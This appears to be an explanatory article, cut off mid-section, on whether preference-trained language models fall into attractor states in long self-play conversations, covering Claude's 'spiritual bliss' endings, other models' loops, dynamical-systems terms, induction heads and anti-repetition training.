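# Do preference-trained language models develop conversational attractor states over long interactions?

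## What is an attractor in a conversation?

A large language model is a program that continues text, including text written by another copy of the same program. When two copies exchange messages for dozens of turns, they often stop producing anything new. The February 2026 survey *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, from the MATS research training programme under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, contains a typical case. Two copies of Olmo 3.1 Instruct, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, had 30 turns to talk after an open-ended invitation. In one run, they ended up saying goodbye. One copy wished that "the harbor of our conversation" would stay calm until the two met again. The other called this a beautiful farewell and returned the wish, and the first then repeated it. Each message expressed the same sentiment with small changes in wording, such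 as winds in place of tides.

Researchers often call an ending like this an attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An attractor is a state, cycle or region that a process tends to enter from many starting points and to return to after a small disturbance. A single transcript can't establish that, because it shows only an end state, meaning where the conversation was when observation stopped. To call the farewells an attractor of Olmo, a researcher would need to show that other openings lead there too, and that the copies drift back to farewells after someone interrupts them with, say, a question about tax law. The survey reports no clear attractor for Olmo, because other runs of the same model ended very differently. Whether training on human preferences produced the farewells is a separate question, which requires a comparison with a model that never had such training.

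### How a reply becomes the next input

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program around it draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these steps:

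$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Every token therefore depends on all the tokens before it, including the ones the model itself produced.

Temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The model's raw output is a score $z_i$ for each token, and the program converts scores into probabilities with $p_i = e^{z_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the best token scores two points more than the runner-up. At a temperature of 1 it is about 7 times as likely, at 0.5 about 55 times, and at 2 less than 3 times. Near zero, the program practically always picks the top token, which engineers call greedy decoding. A low temperature makes loops harder to escape, because breaking a repetition takes a less likely token. Consistent with this, *Jais 3* (2026) reports that a family of Arabic-centred models looped most often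 under near-greedy decoding before they were trained against looping.

Random sampling also means that two runs from the same opening can end in different places by chance. The rate at which this happens is the stochastic floor. To show that something else changed where conversations end, a study has to find that runs diverge more often than this.

The model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so anything carried from one turn to the next must be in the text. Lambert describes how a chat template joins the instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long sequence, with markers for who wrote what, ending where the assistant's next turn begins. A reply at turn 3 is therefore part of the input at turn 4 and at every later turn, as long as it fits in the context window. In self-play, a second copy of the model takes the user's place, so the same model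 writes both sides of the conversation, and a slightly grateful reply can make a grateful answer more likely.

Some experiments pass the whole history to the model at each turn, while others pass only the last output or a trimmed version of the history. This context-update rule affects what "the same state" can mean. If the model receives only the last output, a repeated output is a repeated state, and the probabilities of what follows are the same as they were the first time. If it receives the whole history, the input grows every turn and never repeats exactly (ten identical goodbyes are a different input from nine), so the researcher has to specify which property of the text recurs.

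### What each stage of training rewards

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain a base model on huge amounts of mostly web text, training it to predict each next token. The base model continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue the pattern by asking the same question about Germany and then Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but uses example answers as the text, so the model learns to imitate them token by token.

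Preference training starts from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the language model then gets rewarded for whole answers that the reward model scores highly. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

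Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started with, and a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further to increase reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to raise the probability of the first relative to the second, measuring both changes against the starting model. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, which makes it an obvious possible cause when a conversation ends in elaborate courtesy.

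Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a short program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the check is usually a set of tests.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is not preference training, because its reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The two are easily confused because RLVR uses methods from RLHF and often comes straight after DPO. If an end state appears only after the RLVR stage, preference training alone did not produce it, though it may have contributed. Checking this requires checkpoints, saved copies of the model from each stage, which the Olmo developers publish. The effects of each kind of training are harder to separate in other models. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning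 model, mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't release full details of their training.

### Fixed points, cycles and basins

A wound pendulum clock illustrates most of the vocabulary. If you push the pendulum hard enough, it swings unevenly a few times and then settles into the same steady beat, whatever the exact strength of the push. That beat is a cycle, because the pendulum keeps passing through the same positions. If the push is too weak to start the mechanism, the pendulum comes to rest hanging straight down. That is a fixed point, a state that leads only to itself. The cycle and the fixed point are both attractors. The pushes that end in the steady beat make up its basin, and the weaker ones make up the basin of the fixed point. The uneven swings at the start are a transient, which is whatever a process does before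 it settles. The beat recovers from a light touch, but a heavy enough one stops the clock by moving the pendulum into the other basin.

The Santa Fe Institute's glossary includes chaotic attractors as well as fixed points and cycles, so an attractor doesn't require exact repetition. Similarly, a conversation might stay on one subject without ever repeating a sentence.

Mathematical definitions of an attractor vary in strictness. Milnor's 1985 definition requires that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up in the set, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starting points. The first condition is weak because that chance can be small, so an ending reached from one opening in fifty could still qualify. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger sense, in which a process that starts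 inside the basin of a cycle converges to that cycle despite small perturbations. The stronger sense is the useful one here, but language models usually sample their tokens at random, so a run can leave an attractor by chance. The definition therefore has to describe tendencies, which are usually formalized with a Markov chain.

We also have to decide when two conversations have ended in the same place. One way is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a separate model so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) turned every reply in a set of debates between models into an embedding of 384 numbers and tracked how the embeddings moved. They also subtracted the average for each debate topic, so that replies wouldn't count as far apart just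 because they were about different topics. The choice of measure can change the result, since the Olmo farewells don't repeat word for word but their embeddings would probably be very close together.

### Four tests

The definitions suggest four tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. Runs settle, so that late turns vary much less than early ones.
2. Runs from different starting points settle in the same place.
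3. Runs return to that place after a disturbance.
4. A model without preference training, in the same set-up, does not do the same.

Settling is the easiest to see, but it is also easy to misjudge, because when a run stops at turn 30, whatever happened last can look like the state the conversation settled into. In the comments under *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one reader questioned a run in which one of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, claimed to have been human all along. The other copy had replied with a question, so the conversation would have continued without the turn limit, and the reader thought the claim looked like a temporary slip. The researcher answered that it had come up only once. It may well have been a brief deviation that happened to come at the end of the run.

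How different the starting points are matters a lot. The survey's five opening prompts were all variations on "talk about whatever you like". Another commenter found them "vaguely hippie-ish" and wondered what effect a more clinical wording would have. That worry seems fair to me, since many of the endings were spiritual in tone.

Ko and Geiping spread their starting points wider.

 They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, repeated some of them with three random seeds, and in a further check replaced the roles of supporter and opposer with neutral ones. Each model's replies still ended up in a region of their own. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins", and the hedge is appropriate, because arriving somewhere from many openings is not yet the same as coming back after a push. (They also use "basin" for the region where runs end, whereas the usual meaning is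 the set of starting points that lead there.)

To test whether a conversation returns to a state after a disturbance, a researcher has to change the text, for example by inserting an off-topic message or deleting a few turns, and then compare the disturbed runs with undisturbed ones. The context-update rule can confound this test. If the history still contains ten goodbyes from before the interruption, the model may return to goodbyes just by copying them, which is weak evidence of where it would go from a fresh start.

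Comparing a chat model with one that lacks preference training tests whether that training causes the attractors. If a chat model passes the other three tests but fails this one, its attractors are real, but preference training isn't needed to explain them. Two explanations in the comments under *models have some pretty funny attractor states* predict different results. One reader thought human feedback had very likely made certain phrasings a high-value output, in which case a base model should end up in different states. The researcher tentatively suggested that long self-play pushes a chat model so far from its training that it reverts to the behaviour of a base model, in which case a base model should end up in similar loops. Base models have never learned to take turns, so the SFT checkpoint of the same model is often a cleaner comparison.

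### Four settings

Self-play is a closed system because the model writes everything after the opening prompt. Mixed play, between different models, is closed too. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two different models answered each other with no system instructions or shared memory, and many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps. The set-up capped each output at 50 tokens, which cut sentences off, and longer outputs might change the pattern.

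A model can also rewrite its own output. Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds, with each new text depending only on the last ($T_{n+1} = P(T_n)$). The versions fell into a two-step cycle, each one resembling the version two rounds earlier. In a sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini went from "safeguard" to "protection" and back to "safeguard". The cycle persisted when the researchers switched prompts at random, and when four models took turns. This is about as close as language models come to behaving like the clock, but the experiment favours cycling, because a paraphrase of a paraphrase can legitimately be the original and because the program kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round, which leaves little to chance.

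A conversation between a model and a person is open, meaning that it includes input no model wrote. The person may change the subject, get bored or leave, and any of their messages could disturb a pattern that was forming. If the conversation settles into a pattern anyway, the model may have led the person into it or the person may have led the model, and it is hard to tell which from the transcript alone.

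Agents that use tools are also open, though their outside input is search results or error messages. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the basic loop in code. The program calls the model, runs the tool the model requested, appends the result to the message history and calls the model again, repeating this as long as the model's output contains another tool request. The paper defines an infinite agentic loop as a structural failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering actions that are costly or add to the state, with no effective limit to stop it. Such a loop can be simply a programming fault, in which case it is not evidence of an attractor in the model.

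Sometimes a conversation repeats both because nothing ends it and because a similar reply is likely each time. In *MARG* (2024), a system of model agents that review scientific papers together, the leading agent would sometimes thank the others after the work was done. The others said it was welcome, the leading agent thanked them for their responses, and the pleasantries continued. A stopping rule would have ended the exchange, but it wouldn't have changed whatever made another thank-you likely.

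## What happens when models are left to talk to each other?

In the best-known experiment on conversational attractors, the models had no task, unlike the agents in MARG, which had papers to review before they started thanking each other. Anthropic ran the experiment for the system card of Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model in May 2025. It connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". The experiment was part of an assessment of the model's possible welfare and was meant to find habits and preferences that show up without a human user.

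### "Spiritual bliss" in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long, and most took a similar course. After greeting each other, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages of empty space. In one example the copies wish each other "Namaste", then exchange stage directions for silence and stillness. The company named this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

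The word counts suggest that the conversations were more alike in vocabulary than in exactly how they ended. "Consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Emoji use varied much more. The most widespread emoji, a dizzy star, appeared in about two thirds of transcripts, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Summaries of the finding often merge the stages. For example, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* applies the label "spiritual bliss" to the outcome of about 100% of open-ended conversations. In Anthropic's own account, 90 to 100% of the conversations turned to consciousness, and only "most" reached the spiritual stage. The difference matters for the attractor question because the conversations began with consciousness, a fairly obvious subject for two AI systems with no other topic. Two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish,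 later discussed the experiments in an interview, *Claude Finds God*. Fish, who set up the open-ended conversations, recalled that basically all of them ended in something like the bliss state. That is stronger than the published wording, but it is a recollection rather than a count.

Conversations that began on other subjects are better evidence for an attractor. Anthropic also ran automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of these reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one test, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. The model began by writing about darknet nodes and kill switches, and ended by writing about a gateless gate and using a Sanskrit name for the Buddha. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Fish for a podcast, also reports that the state appeared in conversations that were adversarial at first. Bowman and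 Fish recount that Bowman wrote prompts meant to produce the dark prophecies seen in AI conversation transcripts that circulated online, but he got almost none, and the models kept reaching the bliss state.

So Opus 4 does reasonably well on the second test, that different starting points lead to the same place. It is less clear how much of the 13% was due to the model under test. Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor in another experiment in the same card, and if the auditors here were also based on Claude, both sides may have steered the conversation in the same direction. The card also reports no experiment that interrupted the bliss state to see whether the copies returned to it.

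One variation suggests that the late stages depend on the set-up. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about 7 turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but typically finished before the spiritual language, emoji and silence. In the main experiment, the program kept prompting them for messages well past that point.

### How the ending changed in later Claude models

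Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of its models. The comparison again used 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, opening with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), while Opus 4.6 most often discussed the performative side of the exchange (46%). Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experience. These often opened with a request that the other copy not give a rehearsed answer.

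The endings changed too. Anthropic found the bliss ending in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead ended 66% and 57% of their conversations by exchanging single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent for longer, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why they couldn't end. In one, after the copies had said goodbye, the first promised to let any further symbol be the last word, but it sent a turtle after the second agreed.

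The 32% can't be compared directly with the "most" reported for Opus 4, because Anthropic describes bliss more narrowly in the 2026 comparison. The 2025 description covers spiritual themes in general, including silence. The 2026 comparison describes bliss as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and counts plain emoji exchanges and blank messages as separate endings. A conversation that faded from cosmic unity into blank messages might therefore count as bliss under the first description but not the second.

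Every generation of Claude tended to lose direction without an outside goal, but what the models looped on differed a lot. Some conversations opened with a small task that the copies had invented, but it faded within a few turns, and they then tried to finish or drifted into loops. Anthropic counted an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview. Since the set-up was the same, differences this large probably come from training, but not necessarily from preference training. Claude models differ in their pretraining data as well as their fine-tuning, as Bowman and Fish point out about earlier versions, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment.

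Anthropic has also looked for spiritual language outside self-play. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes a search of 250,000 real conversations for several behaviours, including spiritual language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on self-interaction in its welfare assessment. The September card for their successors, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes a score for unprompted prayer, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos. The score, based on more than 4,000 automated investigations per model, doesn't vary meaningfully between models. However, an investigator devises the scenarios, so the results can't show where two copies of a current Claude would end up if left to talk without a task.

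### GPT-5.2, Grok and other models

Anthropic's comparisons cover only its own models. The February 2026 survey that recorded Olmo's farewells used a similar set-up to test models from different developers, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Most of the commercial models ended their conversations in a recognisable way of their own. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed systems, and eventually sent each other numbered versions of a notebook with lists of changes. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast descended into word salad such as "YOTTOMNI GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS". Claude tended towards stillness and letting the conversation rest, though at one point a copy remarked that both of them were still responding to explain why they weren't responding.

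The researcher then tried to change the result. When asked to talk about climbing, copies of GPT-5.2 began with a normal conversation, but it got stranger and ended in a loop. A system prompt forbidding the usual system-building didn't prevent it either. Given an open-ended opening, the copies chatted normally for a while but had produced a full branching decision system by turn 22. Combining the climbing topic with the system prompt worked better. In three runs, the copies stayed on climbing to the end, although they discussed it like engineers tracing how one failure causes the next. A climber who read the transcripts thought the copies sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it.

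This is closer to a disturbance test than anything in the Claude cards, because the instruction against the pattern stayed in the text at every turn. I would expect that to eliminate a weak habit. But telling GPT-5.2 what it mustn't build also puts system-building into the context from the first turn, so the prompt is not a clean disturbance.

Giving one copy the role of a human user had mixed effects. Grok's conversations turned to everyday topics such as fantasy football, video-game bosses and bratwurst recipes, but they still escalated. Claude mainly found new ways to end the conversation, such as closing the browser tab. When the researcher paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok, the two invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a five-clause covenant in its honour. Claude eventually pointed out that they were probably stuck in a loop, but Grok continued the ritual and the conversation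 still ended in silence.

Mixed pairs may take longer to become repetitive. One reader compressed the transcript files, because repetitive text shrinks more. Most files from commercial models talking to themselves shrank by a factor of about 9 to 15, and those from mixed pairs by only 3 to 4. But the reader didn't adjust for file length or the number of conversations in each file, which also affect compression.

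The survey is best read as a list of possible outcomes. It has only about five runs per model, one for each opening prompt, and the researcher classified the endings by reading the transcripts, without a fixed rule for what counted as the same ending. Two of the openings also nearly match the examples in Anthropic's 2025 card, so the survey is not an independent check on whether the wording matters. The 20-turn debates by Ko and Geiping are more informative on that question. Another reader suspected that the Claude Opus 4.5 runs used a different system prompt from the one reported, because each copy seemed to respond to the other as an AI from the start.

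Informal replications with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, show that how a conversation starts can matter a lot. One reader ran about 30 conversations from open-ended prompts, and most ended in repeated bullet points about some technology. Another reader started with a copy that had already taken on a mystical persona over earlier chats. That conversation turned to sanctuaries, breath and silence, and the reader said that such personas reliably ended up there. If so, GPT-4o has at least two end states, and a survey that used only fresh copies would miss the mystical one.

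A separate project tried to map a model's states from ordinary conversations. Its author fed the 1,000 longest chats in a public dataset to DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, and after each one asked it to "deeply feel" which part of it was most alive. The author then turned the answers into embeddings, reduced these to 50 dimensions and looked for clusters. Four methods agreed on five clusters. A simple classifier could predict the cluster from the input conversation with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

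These clusters are probably not attractors in the sense used here, because the model answered only once per conversation and its answers had no time to settle into a pattern. About a fifth of the chats were close to pornographic, and one of the clusters was "sensual", which suggests that the answers just carried over the subject of the chat. One commenter noted that the odd wording of the question explained much of the result, and proposed repeating the exercise by plainly asking the model to describe its current state. If the clusters then disappeared, that would mean the original wording had produced them.

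### How a small bias could grow

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the Claude result to what happens when ChatGPT repeatedly copies a picture. When ChatGPT was asked to reproduce a photograph, then its own reproduction, and so on for hundreds of rounds, small errors built up until the people in the picture became grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suggests that the model had a very slight bias towards adding diversity, too small to notice in one image, which compounded because each round started from the previous result. Two copies of Claude are in a similar position, because each responds to a slightly exaggerated version of itself.

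Alexander gives no equation, but a toy one shows how this could work. Let $s_n$ be how spiritual the $n$th message is, from 0 for an ordinary answer to 1 for full bliss. Suppose each reply keeps a fraction $a$ of the previous message's tone and adds a small bias $b$:

$$s_{n+1} = a\,s_n + b$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, a conversation that starts at 0 reaches only 0.05 after one reply, which nobody would notice. It reaches 0.30 after seven replies and 0.79 after thirty, and it approaches $b/(1-a) = 1$ from any starting point. That makes bliss a fixed point. Now suppose a person keeps asking about flatworms, so that only half the tone carries over. The same bias then levels off at 0.1. (If the copies actively exaggerate each other, $a$ is greater than 1 and the tone grows until something limits it.)

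Astral Codex Ten attributes the bias to the character that models are trained to have. On this view, a model trained to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious picks up the other traits of people like that. The nearest match is "kind of a hippie", and hippies like to talk about consciousness. Bowman broadly agrees, saying in his joint interview with Fish that models learn during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warmer and more open-hearted direction. On this account, training determines the direction of the drift, and feedback makes the conversation settle there. This implies that a base model could drift just as far, towards whatever it was biased towards.

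The main difficulty is that the conversations don't move in one direction. Clara Collier, who co-interviewed Bowman and Fish, observed that a self-reinforcing mood should become more and more manic, but Claude's conversations calm down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails. If talk of consciousness reinforced itself, the copies should get ever deeper into philosophy, but they go from philosophy to mania and then to near emptiness. The toy equation has the same problem, because it can only rise from 0. A better model would need at least one more quantity, perhaps how finished the conversation seems. Each thank-you makes a closing remark more likely, and after several closing remarks there is little left to add.

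Fish was also surprised that this tendency prevailed so consistently over Claude's many others, and suggested that it might be only slightly stronger. The equation makes that plausible, because with the same bias of 0.05, a tendency that carries over at 0.95 ends at 1, while one that carries over at 0.90 ends at 0.5.

Similar behavior may not require a second copy of the model. Anthropic also tested how Mythos Preview responds when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". For about seven turns, the model's replies were confused and commented on the repetition. It then settled on a form of entertainment, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". Since the user's messages never escalated, the escalation must have come from the model's own earlier replies in the conversation history. Both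 the escalation and the later shrinking resemble what happens in self-play.

### Preference or habit?

One reader of the February survey wondered whether the end states reveal what models like. The user steers much of an ordinary chat, but only the model steers self-play, so GPT-5.2's notebooks might mean that it likes engineering. Anthropic had a similar idea when it designed the Opus 4 experiment. It later showed transcripts of the bliss conversations to the model, which described them as positive and worth continuing.

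The same reader objected to this inference because a conversation can reach its end state through a series of locally likely replies, without the model preferring that state to any other. Similarly, a person who is already full may finish a bowl of crisps because each crisp leads to the next, though they would stop if they thought about it for a moment. The bias-amplification account describes this kind of process, so a consistent ending isn't enough by itself to tell a preference from a habit.

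When Anthropic allowed the Opus 4 copies to stop, they usually stopped before the bliss began, which suggests that they reach it out of habit rather than because they want to. The model's later approval of the transcripts is weaker evidence than these choices. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Opus 4 for the same system card, found that simple changes in prompting could dramatically shift its statements about its own consciousness.

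Anthropic also measured preferences directly, by letting Opus 4 choose between two tasks at a time. The model strongly avoided harmful tasks and leaned towards free choice over prescribed work. It showed no consistent preference for any topic across the whole set, although one of its highest-rated tasks, writing a short poem about a complex philosophical concept, might on its own suggest a taste for the themes of the bliss state.

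## Why do language models get stuck repeating themselves?

Language models were getting stuck in loops before preference training became a standard stage of development. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model credited the research to the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated the university's name over and over.

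### Loops in GPT-2

The unicorn text came from beam search, a method that keeps several partial continuations at each step (32 in this case) and outputs the most probable text it finds. Holtzman and colleagues also tested greedy decoding and several other methods, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. 74% of greedy passages were repetitive, as were 29% of those from a beam search with 16 candidates, compared with 0.28% of human text.

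Greedy decoding and beam search both look for probable text, which is a poor goal for open-ended writing. The greedy passages had a perplexity of 1.5, roughly equivalent to choosing between one and two equally likely tokens at each step, while human text had a perplexity of 12.4. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people regularly use words a model rates as fairly unlikely because they avoid stating the obvious.

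Their solution was nucleus sampling. At each step, the program finds the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then draws the next token from that set. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first three add up to 0.95, so the program drops the fourth and rescales the others to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. The set may contain a single token when one is very likely, or hundreds when many continuations are reasonable.

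With $p$ at 0.95, only 0.36% of passages were repetitive. Sampling from all tokens produced even fewer repetitive passages (0.22%), but the text was often incoherent because the many very unlikely tokens together have a substantial probability of being chosen.

Some randomness in sampling prevents nearly all loops within 200 tokens. This may not hold in a much longer conversation, because sampling gives each run more chances to escape a loop but doesn't remove the model's tendency to repeat itself.

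### How repetition reinforces itself

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this on a model about the size of GPT-2 they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. They fed the model up to 100 copies of each sentence and recorded the probability of each token in each copy.

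A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised the average probability almost steadily until it levelled off. This happened even with the random sentences, so the model could start copying a sentence even if it was initially unlikely. The probability of initially likely sentences rose faster and levelled off at a higher value.

A toy example shows why a head start matters. Suppose that after "I love", a model gives "music" a probability of 20% and "oranges" 2%, and that each earlier copy of the sentence multiplies the odds of repeating its last word by five. (These numbers are invented, and real models don't follow such a simple rule.)

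| Earlier copies | "I love music" | "I love oranges" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 56% | 9% |
| 2 | 86% | 34% |
| 3 | 97% | 72% |

A word that was likelier to begin with needs fewer copies in the context to become the model's top prediction. For example, "music" is certain to be the top token after one copy, while "oranges" may need three. Greedy decoding makes repetition worse because it produces sentences that were already likely. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model is especially prone to repeating its own text.

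With sampling, the chance of an exact repeat also depends on the length of the text. If every token has a 95% chance of matching the previous copy, a two-token reply repeats exactly about 90% of the time, but a 40-token reply does so only about 13% of the time. This may partly explain why Claude models that exchanged single emoji could repeat themselves exactly, while Olmo's longer farewells kept changing by a few words.

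### Copying circuits

The leading candidate for the mechanism is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head promotes "sat", then "on", and so on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes these heads as good at repeating whole sequences. This helps a model reproduce names and quotations, and lets it pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt.

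In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict artificial sequences from context, but did no better than chance once their induction heads were switched off. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. The experiment shows that induction heads are needed to pick up patterns, but it didn't test whether removing them stops a model from looping.

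In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied repetition loops in Pythia, a family of base models. They gave the models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and 82% of these prompts led to repetition under greedy decoding. They then compared loops that arose after ordinary text with the same loops started by showing the model two copies. Two attention heads contributed strongly in both cases. After ordinary text, however, their contribution peaked only once the loop had run about twice, when there were two copies to match. Until then, many heads each contributed a little.

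That timing suggests that copying heads help keep a loop going but that something else starts it. These roles may not be fully separate, though. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that the positions of neurons that become active during repetition partly matched those of induction heads in Gemma but didn't match strongly in Pythia or LLaMA. Earlier work summarised in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that the ability to copy is spread across nearly all heads.

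Whether a model gets stuck in a loop can depend on a few tokens. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) replaced two tokens near the beginning of the repetition, which cut the rate of looping from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. The edit came before the repetition had built up, so this result doesn't show that loops are easy to leave. The same change might have much less effect by the tenth copy.

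### Training a model not to repeat

If looping comes from the probabilities, training should be able to reduce it. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) proposed the best-known method. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, by adding a penalty for each unwanted token $c$:

$$-\log\left(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

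The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives the token a probability of 10%, and 2.3 if the probability is 90%. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes two versions of the penalty. The token-level version penalises every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. The sequence-level version has the model write a continuation and penalises tokens in repeated phrases.

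Xu and colleagues compared these methods under greedy decoding. With ordinary training, 14.5% of sentences were duplicates. Token-level unlikelihood reduced this to 7.4%, and adding the sequence-level version reduced it to 0.05%, although the text then often had little to do with the prompt. Neither version removed the self-reinforcement, since a sentence repeated in the input still became more probable with each copy.

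Their own method, DITTO, trains on that situation directly. It shows the model a sentence repeated many times and trains it to make each copy half as probable as the last, so a token at 80% should fall to 40% and then 20%. DITTO left more duplicates than the sequence-level method (2.9%), but the probability of a repeated sentence now dropped quickly.

The result depended on the length of the training text. When Xu and colleagues used repeated text of only 150 tokens, the probabilities fell at first but gradually rose again in longer contexts. If a chat model's training didn't cover texts as long as its conversations, it could similarly avoid loops in single answers but still repeat itself late in a conversation.

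### Loops in reasoning models

Newer models still repeat themselves. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), about 36% of the four-token sequences that Qwen3-8B produced under greedy decoding were repeats. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used almost empty prompts and found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs, with rates from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

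Looping is worst in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, sampling 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. It counted an answer as looping only if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times.

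Every model looped at temperature 0. Among three sizes of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the smallest looped 76% of the time, the middle one 49% and the largest 37%. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the hardest third of problems and 13% on the easiest third.

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model, QwQ-32B, but it got stuck in loops in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher. A perfect imitator would have looped as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues argue that much of the looping comes from errors in what the student learned.

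They propose two ways in which such errors produce loops. In the first, the model takes an easy step instead of a hard one. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Going back to the start is now the most likely single action, so greedy decoding picks it, returns to the same choice and picks it again. When they trained a small model on a maze-like task with five branches, it did roughly this. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal 5% of the time, less than the 20% it would have got by guessing a branch.

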